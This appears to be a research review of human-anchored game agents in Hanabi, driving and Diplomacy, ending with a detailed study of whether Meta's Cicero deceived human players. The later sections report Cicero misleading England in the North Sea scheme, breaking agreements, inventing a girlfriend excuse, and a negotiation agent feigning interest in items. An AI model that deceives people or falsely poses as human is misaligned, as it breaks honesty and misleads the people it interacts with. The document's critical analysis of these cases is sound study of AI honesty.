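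The experts' comments on BRBot are more consistent, and they describe what overfitting to a clone might look like to opponents. One expert said that BRBot was "hyperactively trying to coordinate" and sent friendly signals to every rival at once, which made the signals useless. Another saw support orders with no strategy behind them. The third said that its orders sometimes suggested that other players could take its supply centers. A clone may respond well to such gestures because the players who made them in the human games usually meant them. The human players facing BRBot attacked it instead. This reading of the comments is an inference, since Bakhtin and colleagues did not test how the clone responds to stray support orders.

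### How much human data does it take?

The Hanabi and Diplomacy agents learned from large collections of human games, and most activities have no comparable data. Hu and colleagues say this need for data is their method's main limitation. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a public contest to find out what agents can do with less data. Contestants get 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player Hanabi games. Their agents then play 1,000 games with human proxies. The organizers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train with them.

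The organizers built the proxies from 147,621 games on the website hanab.live, whose players follow a shared set of published conventions. They cloned the players and then improved the clones by self-play with a penalty. The training objective gives weight 1 − λ to the game score and weight λ to the divergence D_KL(τ‖π), where τ is the clone and π is the proxy. The two-player proxies use weights of 0.2 and 0.3. (These values aren't comparable with piKL's λ, which multiplies a penalty measured in points.)

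The penalty kept the proxies human-like while self-play made them more reliable. In three-player games with copies of themselves, the clones lost all three lives at least two-thirds of the time, and the proxies did so at most 0.34% of the time. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points, 3 to 4 more than their clones. They predicted 63% of unseen human moves, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones.

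Dizdarević and colleagues also tested how the strength of the penalty affects an agent. They trained two-player agents that started from the same clone and differed only in λ. The agent trained without a penalty lost most of its human habits. It predicted only 33% of human moves and scored badly with the clone, though it scored well with its own copy. Agents predicted 57% of human moves at λ = 0.08 and 67%, the same as the clone, at λ = 0.70. Scores with a copy peaked in between, at 23.42 for λ = 0.13. With the strongest penalty, the agent regained some of the clone's fragility, and 113 of 5,000 games ended with a score of zero.

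The table shows the average scores with the proxies. The small dataset is the one that contestants receive.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Small dataset | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a penalty | Small dataset | 12.76 | 14.03 |
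| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone | Small dataset | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| The proxies themselves | Full dataset | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In two-player games, the best agent eligible for the contest used no human data. Among agents that learned from the small dataset, the one penalized for departing from a clone of human play scored 6.7 points less than a plain best response in two-player games and 2.1 points more in three-player games. A clone trained on so few games loses nearly every game it plays, so the penalty held the agent near bad play. But the two agents also used different network designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

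With the full dataset, a best response trained without a penalty scored 22.59 in two-player games, almost as much as the proxies themselves. This probably overstates how well it would do with people, because the clone it trained with and the proxies it faced were built from the same games with the same method. Liang and colleagues found that such a test in Overcooked did not show a large difference between agents that appeared when they played with real people. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies with people and list this as future work.

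They also tested the early-2025 language model DeepSeek-R1, which got only written instructions. In two-player games it averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when the instructions described the players' conventions. In three-player games it averaged 14.62 with the conventions, ahead of every contest agent in the table, though it played only 100 games. Newer models may do much better.

Data from a single person can also be very useful. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* describes Cyclone, which Nicholas Kantack built for a 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Cyclone scores every legal move on 12 factors, such as the chance that a card is playable or whether a hint singles out one card. Its style of play depends entirely on how it weights these factors.

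Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and tuned Cyclone's weights to match as many as possible, reaching 64.2%. He then froze that version as a clone of himself and tuned a new set of weights to score well with it. The new version discarded more readily, which spared its partner from choosing what to throw away. It also learned to avoid hints that single out an unplayable card, which the clone treated as harmless.

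In the contest, 21 people who had never played with Cyclone averaged 16.5 points with it, about 4 more than with an off-belief agent. Cyclone's training included no penalty for departing from human play, but its 12 factors may have had a similar effect, since an agent that can only reweight considerations people use has little room to invent private conventions.

The off-belief results also depend heavily on which people a test represents. An off-belief agent averaged about 12.5 with Kantack's 21 players. Hu and colleagues reported scores of around 16 for recent methods without human data, including off-belief learning, when paired with a clone of Board Game Arena players. The level-4 agent averaged 21.04 with proxies of hanab.live players. The agents may not have been identical, but a likely explanation for much of the spread is that hanab.live players share a strict code, and off-belief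 agents develop one of those players' main habits on their own, playing a card as soon as a hint points to it.

### Driving among recorded people

Tests of driving agents tied to human behavior have used recordings of people instead of live drivers. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained cars by self-play in 200 traffic scenarios, with a small penalty (λ = 0.06) for departing from the model's behavior. In those scenarios, cars trained with and without the penalty performed about equally well alongside copies of themselves. Both reached their destination 93% of the time, and they collided in 3.0% of cases with the penalty and 4.0% without it.

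The difference appeared when one car drove among recorded traffic. The table shows the results in 10,000 scenarios not used in training. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also trained some cars in traffic where every other vehicle followed its recorded path.

| How the car trained | Penalty? | Reached its goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | – | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play | No | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
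| Self-play | Yes | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| Among recordings | No | 71.7% | 19.5% | 10.3% |
| Among recordings | Yes | 72.7% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions for cars trained by self-play and also reduced them for cars trained among recordings of human drivers. The cars trained among recordings are the closest driving equivalent of a best response to a human model, so the penalty provided a benefit that training with human partners did not. In both cases, the penalty made the cars leave the road slightly more often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute this to the cars imitating the clone's mistakes, though the cars ignored most of them.

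The gap was widest where cars had to respond to one another. In the training scenarios, a self-play car without the penalty collided 40% to 65% of the time when its path crossed at least one other vehicle's. The penalized car's collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher than when it drove among copies of itself. After watching 50 scenarios, the researchers concluded that the penalized cars kept more distance and drove in a style that fit the recorded traffic better.

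These collision rates are far too high for a real road. The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues lowered them by training on about 140 times as much simulated driving. With 30 minutes of human data, the penalized car caused collisions in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 1.6% for a leading imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. The imitation model collided in 6.1% of cases when every car was a copy of it.

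Cars trained among the recordings did even better on the recorded traffic, causing collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenarios. When all the cars were copies of one another, their rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%, while the rate for the penalized self-play cars was about 0.2%. Because recorded drivers don't react, a car that practices only with recordings learns to drive around people who ignore it, and tests with recordings reward that skill. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only real driving can measure compatibility with people, and they suggest testing alongside people in virtual reality as an intermediate step.

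### What the penalty adds to a plain human model

The Diplomacy tournament is the only one of these experiments in which people faced a self-play agent, a best response to a clone and a human-anchored agent. The agents' average scores were 13%, 23% and 26% to 27%, respectively. Most of the improvement came from using a human model, a gain of about two standard errors. The human-anchored method added another three or four points, which is less than one standard error. In Hanabi, the corresponding gain over the baseline was half a point with strangers and one point with experts.

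All of these differences favor the human-anchored agents, as do the games among programs, so the gain is probably real. But it is small compared with the gain from human data, and no single result with people establishes it. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. David Wu, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown co-authored both the Hanabi and the Diplomacy studies.

The penalty has larger effects on agents trained by self-play. Adding it to self-play halves collisions among recorded drivers and keeps a Hanabi agent's conventions compatible with the clone's. The penalty has less to correct in an agent trained as a best response to a clone, because that agent already has a human-like partner to adapt to.

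The agents that did best with people were also not held very close to human play. Diplodocus used the penalty mainly to predict its opponents, and the piKL3 agent trained with a λ of only 0.1 in a game worth up to 25 points. Their success is evidence that a penalty helps agents model other people better, but much weaker evidence about how well an agent performs when the penalty strongly restricts its own behavior.

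## How did Cicero, the Diplomacy agent, connect its words to its moves?

Diplodocus played Diplomacy without messages. In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, which could play the full game, negotiating privately with each of the other players in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), and the team included the researchers who had built Diplodocus.

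Agreements in Diplomacy aren't binding, so an agent has to work out what a player's messages imply about that player's next move, and it has to keep its own messages consistent with its plans. In Cicero, a planner chooses moves and a language model writes messages. The two are connected by an intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's networks were trained on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, about 40,000 of which included messages, 12.9 million in all.

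### Predicting what the other players will do

Cicero replans the turn whenever it sends or receives a message. First, a network trained on the human games predicts every player's orders from the board, the recent moves and Cicero's own conversations. This prediction is the anchor policy τ, which plays the same role as in Diplodocus but now changes with what people say.

In one test position, Cicero, playing France, was fighting England and had proposed a truce. When England agreed to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet withdrew too, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would leave, and it withdrew. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust Cicero, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an English attack, and it attacked with its fleet.

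A network that only imitates people is easy to exploit. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The network first gave a 94% chance that England would carry an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the network changed its prediction to an 85% chance of Belgium. In human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the network had learned to predict the move from the thanks.

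The piKL algorithm corrects each prediction by shifting it toward moves that would benefit the player making them. In another version of the truce, England offered to leave the Channel only if Cicero also moved its units out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rejected those moves because they would have left Cicero too exposed.

Diplodocus planned for all seven players at once, which doesn't suit a game with private conversations. If Cicero, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France shouldn't be able to respond to that plan. Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL separately with each of the other six players. In each of 256 rounds, Cicero and the other player choose moves, and a policy that doesn't take messages as input supplies moves for the remaining five.

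Cicero predicts the other player's moves without trying to classify their messages as true or false. Like Diplodocus, it draws an anchor strength λ for that player in each round, in Cicero's case from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. The prediction therefore allows both for players who do what people usually do after such a conversation and for players who do whatever benefits them most.

The six predictions are still independent of one another, although other players coordinate in conversations that Cicero has no access to. For example, Germany may have promised to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich. The messages available to Cicero don't show which, but its predicted orders for the two players should match. It therefore samples 1,000 combinations of orders and gives more weight to those that fit together, using correlations learned in training.

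### Choosing a move and keeping a promise

Cicero then picks the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003,

where u(a) is its expected final score on a scale from 0 to 1. This λ is lower than five of the six values it assumes for other players. Cicero settles on a single action instead of a range of probabilities, so that its messages and its orders can refer to the same plan. When the negotiation period ends, it plays the action it computed most recently.

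A promise affects this choice through τ. People usually keep a promise to support an ally's attack, so once Cicero has sent such a message, the network gives the promised order a higher probability and orders that would break the promise a lower one. If a hostile order falls from 20% to 2% after a promise, its value to Cicero drops by 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Brown and colleagues say that this small λ made Cicero prefer actions consistent with its dialogue when several had similar predicted values.

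### From a plan to a message

Cicero's intent combines its own chosen action with an action for the recipient. To keep the recipient's action plausible, Cicero considers only actions at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both in the piKL prediction and in a model of what people would talk about at that point. From these, it picks the action with the highest expected score for itself.

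Bakhtin and colleagues write that basing Cicero's messages on its real plan maximizes honesty and coordination but can reveal an attack to its target. They reduced this risk by filtering messages rather than giving the language model a false plan.

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained first on internet text and then on the Diplomacy messages. It writes different messages for different intents in the same position. In one example, Cicero, playing England, asked France for support when it planned to land in Belgium and offered support when it planned to help France take Belgium.

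### Labeling messages with intents

To train the language model this way, the researchers needed an intent for every human message, but the game records contain only messages and orders. A player's orders are an unreliable label for intent because the player may have been lying or may have changed plans. The researchers therefore trained another network to predict the moves that a message implied, and used its predictions as labels.

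The researchers first removed turns in which a player may have lied from this network's training data. For each turn, a language model estimated how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores, so the network learned mostly from players whose orders matched their words.

To label a message, the researchers gave the network only the conversation up to that point, then added invented messages in which both players said they had entered the orders, so that the network would predict moves as if the two had agreed. On 194 hand-labeled messages, a basic network's predictions contained the right orders 77% of the time. This rose to 87% when the researchers started from a network already trained on Diplomacy dialogue, to 93% when they added the invented agreements, and to 97% when they also removed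 the suspicious turns.

This procedure left lies in the language model's training data but labeled them with the moves they described, not the moves the liar went on to make. The language model thus learned to write messages that fit whatever plan it receives. Cicero's messages are largely honest because the planner gives the model Cicero's real plan.

Two Diplomacy experts from the team rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the model wrote each one. The table shows the share of messages that passed each test, before any filtering.

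| Model's input | Fits the board | Fits the agent's plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Giving the model the board accounted for most of the improvement in how well its messages fit the board, and giving it the intent accounted for more than half of the improvement in how well they fit the plan. Even with both, about one message in 14 didn't match what Cicero was planning to do.

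### Filtering the messages

The first filter screens messages for nonsense. The researchers trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from ones that a program had corrupted, for example by swapping country names or rewriting half of the words. Cicero discards a message if any classifier's score exceeds its threshold. In a test on 362 messages labeled by experts, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. In live games, they rejected 53% of the messages the language model wrote.

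A second filter is meant to remove messages that contradict the intent. It uses a network that predicts actions from dialogue, and drops a message if adding it makes Cicero's planned action noticeably less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted their intent, the filter caught 65% of the contradictions (about 13) and removed 24% of the other messages (roughly 240). A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games agreed most of the rejected messages weren't clear contradictions, but thought the remaining dialogue was better without them.

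Cicero uses a value filter to reduce the risk of revealing too much in its messages. It writes eight candidate messages and uses piKL to predict how the recipient would act after reading each one. It then calculates its own expected score if it plays its planned action against that response. If the best and worst candidates' scores differ by at least 0.007 points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it drops the worst three and picks at random from the rest. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. Experts compared messages the filter had kept with ones it had dropped, and when they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

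In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert on the Cicero team, describes a side effect of filtering Cicero's messages. When Cicero had decided to attack a player, he recalls, the filter rejected every candidate message that was honest about the plan, so Cicero sent that player nothing. The published value filter drops only three of every eight messages, so it couldn't have caused this silence alone. The other filters, or the separate model that decides whether to write to a player, probably contributed.

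Simpler rules block insults, repeated messages and certain words and phrases. For example, Cicero can't write "timezone" or "previous game", because the language model tended to invent facts about its personal life and past games.

### Learning the value of a position

All of these steps rely on a network that estimates each player's final score from a position. Scores from human games are noisy, so the researchers trained the network by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, as they had with Diplodocus. But players in the full game also coordinate by talking, and simulating millions of conversations would have taken too much computation.

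They relied instead on the traces that conversations leave in people's orders. A network that predicts all seven players' orders together learns, for example, that a support order tends to come with the move it supports, even if it never sees the messages that arranged them. This joint prediction τ(a) became the anchor. If a is a combination of actions for all seven players and a_i is player i's part of it, the players' joint policy is

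π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Σ_i Q_i(a_i)/λ),

where Q_i(a_i) is the expected score of player i's action. The formula is the same as piKL's except that it anchors the players as a group, so combinations that people often play together remain likely. With 35 candidate actions per player there are about 64 billion combinations, too many to list, so the program estimated the policy from samples. It used λ = 0.03, and the anchor stayed fixed throughout.

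The researchers tested the resulting value network by having one agent play against six human-imitating agents that coordinated their orders. The agent averaged 55% of the score with this network and 47% with one trained by Diplodocus's method. Against agents that acted independently, it averaged 22% with the new network and 26% with the old one. We would expect this if the new network had learned to rely on coordination.

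### Results in the online league

Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Negotiation turns lasted five minutes, and games ended after the game year 1908. The organizers did not tell its 82 opponents that they were playing with an AI, and nobody identified it during play.

Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with the 14.3% that an even split among the seven players would give. The six people in each game shared the rest and averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and it is fourth out of 46 in the supplement's list of scores. It was second among the 19 who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament held within the league.

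The supplement gives no margin of error for Cicero's average. Diplodocus's averages over 50 games had margins of 4 points. If Cicero's margin is similar, Cicero was clearly better than an average player in this league, but its exact rank is much less certain.

### How much the words contributed

A strong planner could have earned most of this score without saying anything useful. To check, Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero played in the league with those it would have played before any messages that turn. They measured coordination by counting the supports Cicero gave to or received from other players where the supported move took place. Negotiation raised the count from 2.1 per game to 2.6, still below the 3.5 that people averaged in these games.

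The case for intents rests on the expert ratings, because simulated games don't show that intents raised Cicero's score. Against six agents that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without them. But the imitation agents responded mainly to how many messages they received. When Cicero sent about four times as many, its score rose to 50.4%, and it didn't fall when the researchers removed the intents and all the filters. The imitation agents had learned to treat frequent messages as a sign of friendship, because people who write to each other a lot are usually on good terms. Against six copies of Cicero, sending more messages made almost no difference to its score.

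Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero independently in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, running 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could communicate. The most useful form of communication, which allowed only messages about moves, added 0.2 supply centers (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia.

They also ran 24 games with people. Cicero won 20, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally skilled. The researchers recorded each person's planned moves before negotiation, which let them measure persuasion. People made a move they hadn't planned 10.9% of the time when Cicero suggested it and 21.1% of the time when another person suggested it.

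Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's results come mainly from strategy. The evidence supports this, but neither team tested a silent Cicero with people in games where everyone else could talk. People might well turn on a player who never answers them, so language may have mattered more in the league than the games among copies of Cicero suggest.

### Limits of the design

Bakhtin and colleagues state that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions. It did not model how a message would affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game. When the planner considered breaking a promise, it therefore didn't count any resulting loss of trust, except as far as the value network could infer that loss from the board and recent orders.

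Intents also contained only moves, so the planner couldn't direct the language model to ask a question or give a reason. The model could still do either if people tended to in similar conversations. Some contradictions got past the filters. Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the announcement of the agent, shows a game in which Cicero, as Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the same move. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such errors didn't expose Cicero as an AI because people make similar mistakes when they have only five minutes to negotiate.

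General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without a separate planner or any training on it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026), each model wrote both its messages and its orders from a text description of the board. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Cicero largely avoided this mistake because its planner gave the language model only legal moves to discuss. The models' opponents were also language models, so these games don't show how well such agents would negotiate with people.

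## Did Cicero deceive the people it played with?

Cicero's developers presented it as an honest agent because its planner gave its language model real planned moves to write about. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but say they controlled Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta's project page presents this honesty as a strength. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote on Twitter that the team had designed Cicero never to backstab intentionally, and that all its messages matched the actions it planned at the time, though its plans sometimes changed. A team member answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official also said that Cicero doesn't always follow through on what it discusses, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents".

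Lewis claims only that a message is sincere when Cicero sends it. Under that claim, Cicero could still break its word later and say nothing when its plan changes.

In *AI Deception* (2023), a survey later published in the journal *Patterns* (2024), Peter Park and colleagues disputed the claim. They argue that for a commitment to be honest, a player must mean it when making it and then keep it. They searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and reported failures of both kinds, along with a false statement unrelated to the game. They did not trace these exchanges to particular parts of the system. The supplement to the Cicero paper describes the parts in enough detail to infer which could have produced each message, but confirming the inference would require a record of the plan behind every message.

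### The North Sea scheme

In the most serious example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain Cicero's betrayal of England, because Cicero reassured England only after planning the betrayal with Germany. That order of events rules out a single change of plan, but Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message, so its plan could have switched to defending England and then back again.

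Cicero's hardware setup makes such a switch less of a coincidence than it sounds. To keep up with five-minute turns, Bakhtin and colleagues ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine. The machines worked independently, so a message in progress could be slightly out of date about the other conversations. One machine could therefore have written to England from a plan to support it while another wrote to Germany from a plan to attack England. England would then have been misled even though each message matched a plan.

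A second possibility is that the language model contradicted Cicero's plan and the filter missed it. If the error rates from the expert ratings and the filter test described earlier held in the league, roughly 50 to 180 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent there, or 1% to 3.5%, contradicted its plan. The higher figure comes from the expert ratings and is probably too high, because the experts had picked the positions for being interesting.

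The value filter may also have contributed. It was the only component that chose messages by their predicted effect on the recipient, and it favored those after which Cicero's planned action would score well. If Cicero planned an attack, a message that left England unguarded would rank above one that put England on alert. The language model wrote all eight candidates to fit the real plan, so the filter could not make the model write a lie, but it would tend to keep a candidate that happened to be falsely reassuring. The contradiction filter worked against this, since a false reassurance makes the planned attack look less likely.

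Replanning could explain why Cicero reassured England, but it doesn't excuse Cicero's last message to Germany, which mentioned that England thought France was supporting him. The language model had access to all six of Cicero's conversations, including the promise to England. Once the plan was to attack, nothing in the system corrected England's false belief, and the message to Germany made use of it.

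### Broken agreements

Park and colleagues give two examples of Cicero breaking agreements. Playing France, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement.

Replanning is the obvious explanation, and neither example contradicts Lewis's statement. But such agreements usually cover several turns, and Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current one. For later turns, a network trained to predict what a person writing the next message would have in mind supplied the intent. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to save time, and because the future of the game was too uncertain for careful choices to matter much. The contradiction filter also checked messages only against Cicero's orders for the current turn.

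When Cicero made a promise about next year, it therefore had no plan of its own for that year. The promise is hard to call a lie, because Cicero had no plan to misstate, but it is just as hard to call sincere.

Cicero also had no reliable way to take back a promise. The network that decided when to write to a player did not take Cicero's plan as input. Bakhtin and colleagues added a rule that prompted a message when Cicero planned to cooperate with a player or attack a common enemy, but they describe no rule for telling a player that Cicero had dropped an agreed plan. The planner also left out most of the trust Cicero would lose by breaking a promise, so Cicero had little reason to keep its word once a better move appeared.

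When the Russian player asked why Cicero had attacked, it replied that it had expected Russia to take the certain gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. This explanation can't have come from the planner's reasoning, because intents contained only moves, not reasons. It may still have been accurate, since the planner does predict how likely other players are to attack, but the language model wrote it because it resembled what people say in that position. Bakhtin and colleagues knew that the model was bad at explaining complicated decisions and trained one of the 16 nonsense classifiers to catch unsound justifications.

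### The girlfriend

In the third kind of example, Cicero's infrastructure failed for 10 minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The planner had no role in this message. The language model learned from human games, where players often discuss their personal lives, and it had no information about why Cicero had been away. The developers had blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "internet", to prevent such inventions, but this one got through. The contradiction filter could not catch it because the excuse did not mention moves. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it more. If so, the benefit was probably accidental, since the excuse would hardly change the moves that the value filter predicted.

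It was still the plainest falsehood of the three, and it supported a false belief that the researchers had created by not telling Cicero's opponents that one player was a program. They said they did this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and because they expected people to treat a known program differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. The website did tell its users that it took part in AI research. After the experiment, the team informed all the participants and asked permission to publish their conversations.

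Some accounts of the survey go further than its evidence. The Washington Times (2024) quotes Park as saying that Cicero "had learned to be a master of deception", and reports that it got better at deception the more it was used. The survey's discussion of Cicero doesn't measure change over time, estimate how often Cicero misled people, or compare it with human players, who also lie in Diplomacy.

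### Counting lies and broken promises

Counting lies requires knowing what the sender believed. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had members of the Diplomacy community record, as they played, whether each message they sent was meant to be truthful and whether they believed each message they received. This produced 17,289 messages labeled by both sender and recipient.

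Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same approach in their 24 games with Cicero, which took more than 200 human player-hours. Before each game, they told the players that a computer was taking part. People marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. They could mark anything they felt was deceptive, including a broken commitment, a lie about another player or a vague answer about an alliance.

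Cicero couldn't label its own messages, so the researchers also needed a measure that worked for both Cicero and the human players. They trained a program on 8,878 hand-labeled utterances to extract the moves discussed in each message. The program counted a broken commitment when a player said or agreed that it would make a move but left that move out of its final orders. It counted a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that it had not planned before the negotiation.

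The table shows the results. The shares of lies are calculated from the paper's counts, using the number of messages sent to each kind of recipient.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Sender marked as a lie | Recipient suspected a lie | Broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 5.3% | – | 1.2% | 8.6% |
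| Cicero to person | 6,960 | – | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | – | – | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The persuasion result is fairly clear, since people and Cicero each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages, and people succeeded more often.

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than the people it played with, but about as many per game, because it wrote nearly twice as many messages. On average, each copy of Cicero wrote about 205 messages and broke 1.3 commitments per game, compared with 107 messages and 1.4 broken commitments for each person.

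Neither count is precise. When the researchers checked a sample of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments the program reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. The program also misses deception that doesn't involve a specific move. In one game, it could not detect that a person playing Italy had agreed to an alliance with Cicero and then betrayed it.

These figures also don't test the developers' own claim, which is about whether a message matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it. The program compares messages with the final orders, so it can't distinguish an insincere promise from a sincere one that Cicero later dropped. Comparing each message with Cicero's plan at the time would show the difference.

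### How well people noticed

Recipients were poor at spotting lies. People marked 45 of their messages to one another as lies. Recipients suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages, but only five of those were marked lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of deceptive proposals in Diplomacy, likewise notes that typical players struggle to recognize when an offer is too good to be true, although skilled players learn to.

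Players suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as messages from people, even though Cicero broke fewer commitments per message. Distrust of a machine may explain part of this difference. The players knew that a program was in the game, and by the end they could usually tell which opponents were Cicero, with an average F-score of 0.81 (the score accounts for both missed identifications and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). In the original league, where players had not been warned, they may have been less suspicious.

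People also lied to Cicero more than twice as often as they lied to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. Since people's rate of lying depends on whom they are talking to, the 2% rate among people may be a better baseline than the 4.3% rate across all their messages. Both figures count only lies that players admitted to.

### Did honesty help Cicero win?

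Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the Cicero team, told Vice in 2023 that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie. He said the language model had to overcome the amount of lying in its training data to become good, and that its results were better even when it told a player that it was attacking them. Goff said Cicero learned not to volunteer information without a purpose, but would usually answer a direct question honestly.

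The published experiments don't test this claim directly, because the simulated opponents responded mostly to the number of messages, not their content. The claim is plausible for expert play, where a reputation for honesty is valuable. It is harder to assess in an anonymous league, where players couldn't see one another's usernames, so they couldn't easily recognize someone who had betrayed them in an earlier game.

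Adam Lerer, another of the developers, gave a different reason for avoiding deception. He wrote that the team abandoned it partly because Cicero was not very good at working out how much a particular lie would hurt its ability to cooperate later. This fits with Goff's account, since an agent that can't estimate the harm from a lie will probably lie at the wrong times. But this reason for honesty depends on a weakness of the planner, and an agent that could predict when a lie would go unpunished might score higher by telling one.

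### Does lying count in a game that expects it?

Park and colleagues apply their definition of deception to games too, including to Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed people into folding. The definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals of its own. They say that what matters for judging risk is whether we would call the same behavior deceptive in a person.

The main objection is that Diplomacy players accept the possibility of lies when they join a game, so a player who believes a false promise has been outplayed. This is a good argument that England's player wasn't wronged, but it doesn't show that they weren't deceived. England had a false belief about what France would do, and that belief helped Cicero and Germany.

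Consent matters more to whether Cicero manipulated people, because manipulation depends on whether they would object to its methods if they saw them. Most Diplomacy players would not object to a false promise of support. Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend is different, because players who accept lies about troop movements have not thereby agreed to be misled about whether an opponent is a person. Some might not mind that either, but the researchers had not given them the choice in advance.

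Park and colleagues also conclude from Cicero that AI systems "can still unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when developers try to make them honest, as Meta did. This point doesn't depend on whether Cicero's lies did any harm. The transcripts show that the honesty measures failed in some cases, but not that Cicero learned deception as a way to win. Its language model was trained only to imitate human messages, and its reinforcement learning involved no conversation, so training never rewarded a message for misleading someone. The value filter did select messages by their predicted effect, but the developers wrote its rule.

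Another system in the survey is a better example of deception that emerged from pursuing a goal. A team at Meta trained an agent to negotiate over how to divide items, and it learned to feign interest in items it didn't want so that it could later give them up as a concession.

Recent Diplomacy agents built from general-purpose language models, such as those in the games that Duffy and colleagues ran, have no separate planner to give the model real moves to write about and no filter to compare its messages with those moves. Their honesty therefore depends on their training and instructions, and the Cicero developers' defense that every message starts from a real plan doesn't apply to them.

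## What does a penalty for departing from human play rule out?

Human-anchored agents can mislead people much as other players do, but the penalty should at least keep them from doing things that people almost never do. We can use the KL divergence to calculate the extent of that protection.

### The limit on a single act

Take some act, such as breaking a promise. Let p be the probability that the anchor policy τ gives it and x the probability that the agent's policy π gives it, and suppose that D_KL(π‖τ) is at most ε nats. Sorting all the available actions into two groups, the act and everything else, can only lower the divergence, so

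x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ ε.

The terms x ln x and (1 − x) ln(1 − x) add up to at least −ln 2, and the term (1 − x) ln(1/(1 − p)) is never negative. The inequality therefore implies

x ≤ (ε + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

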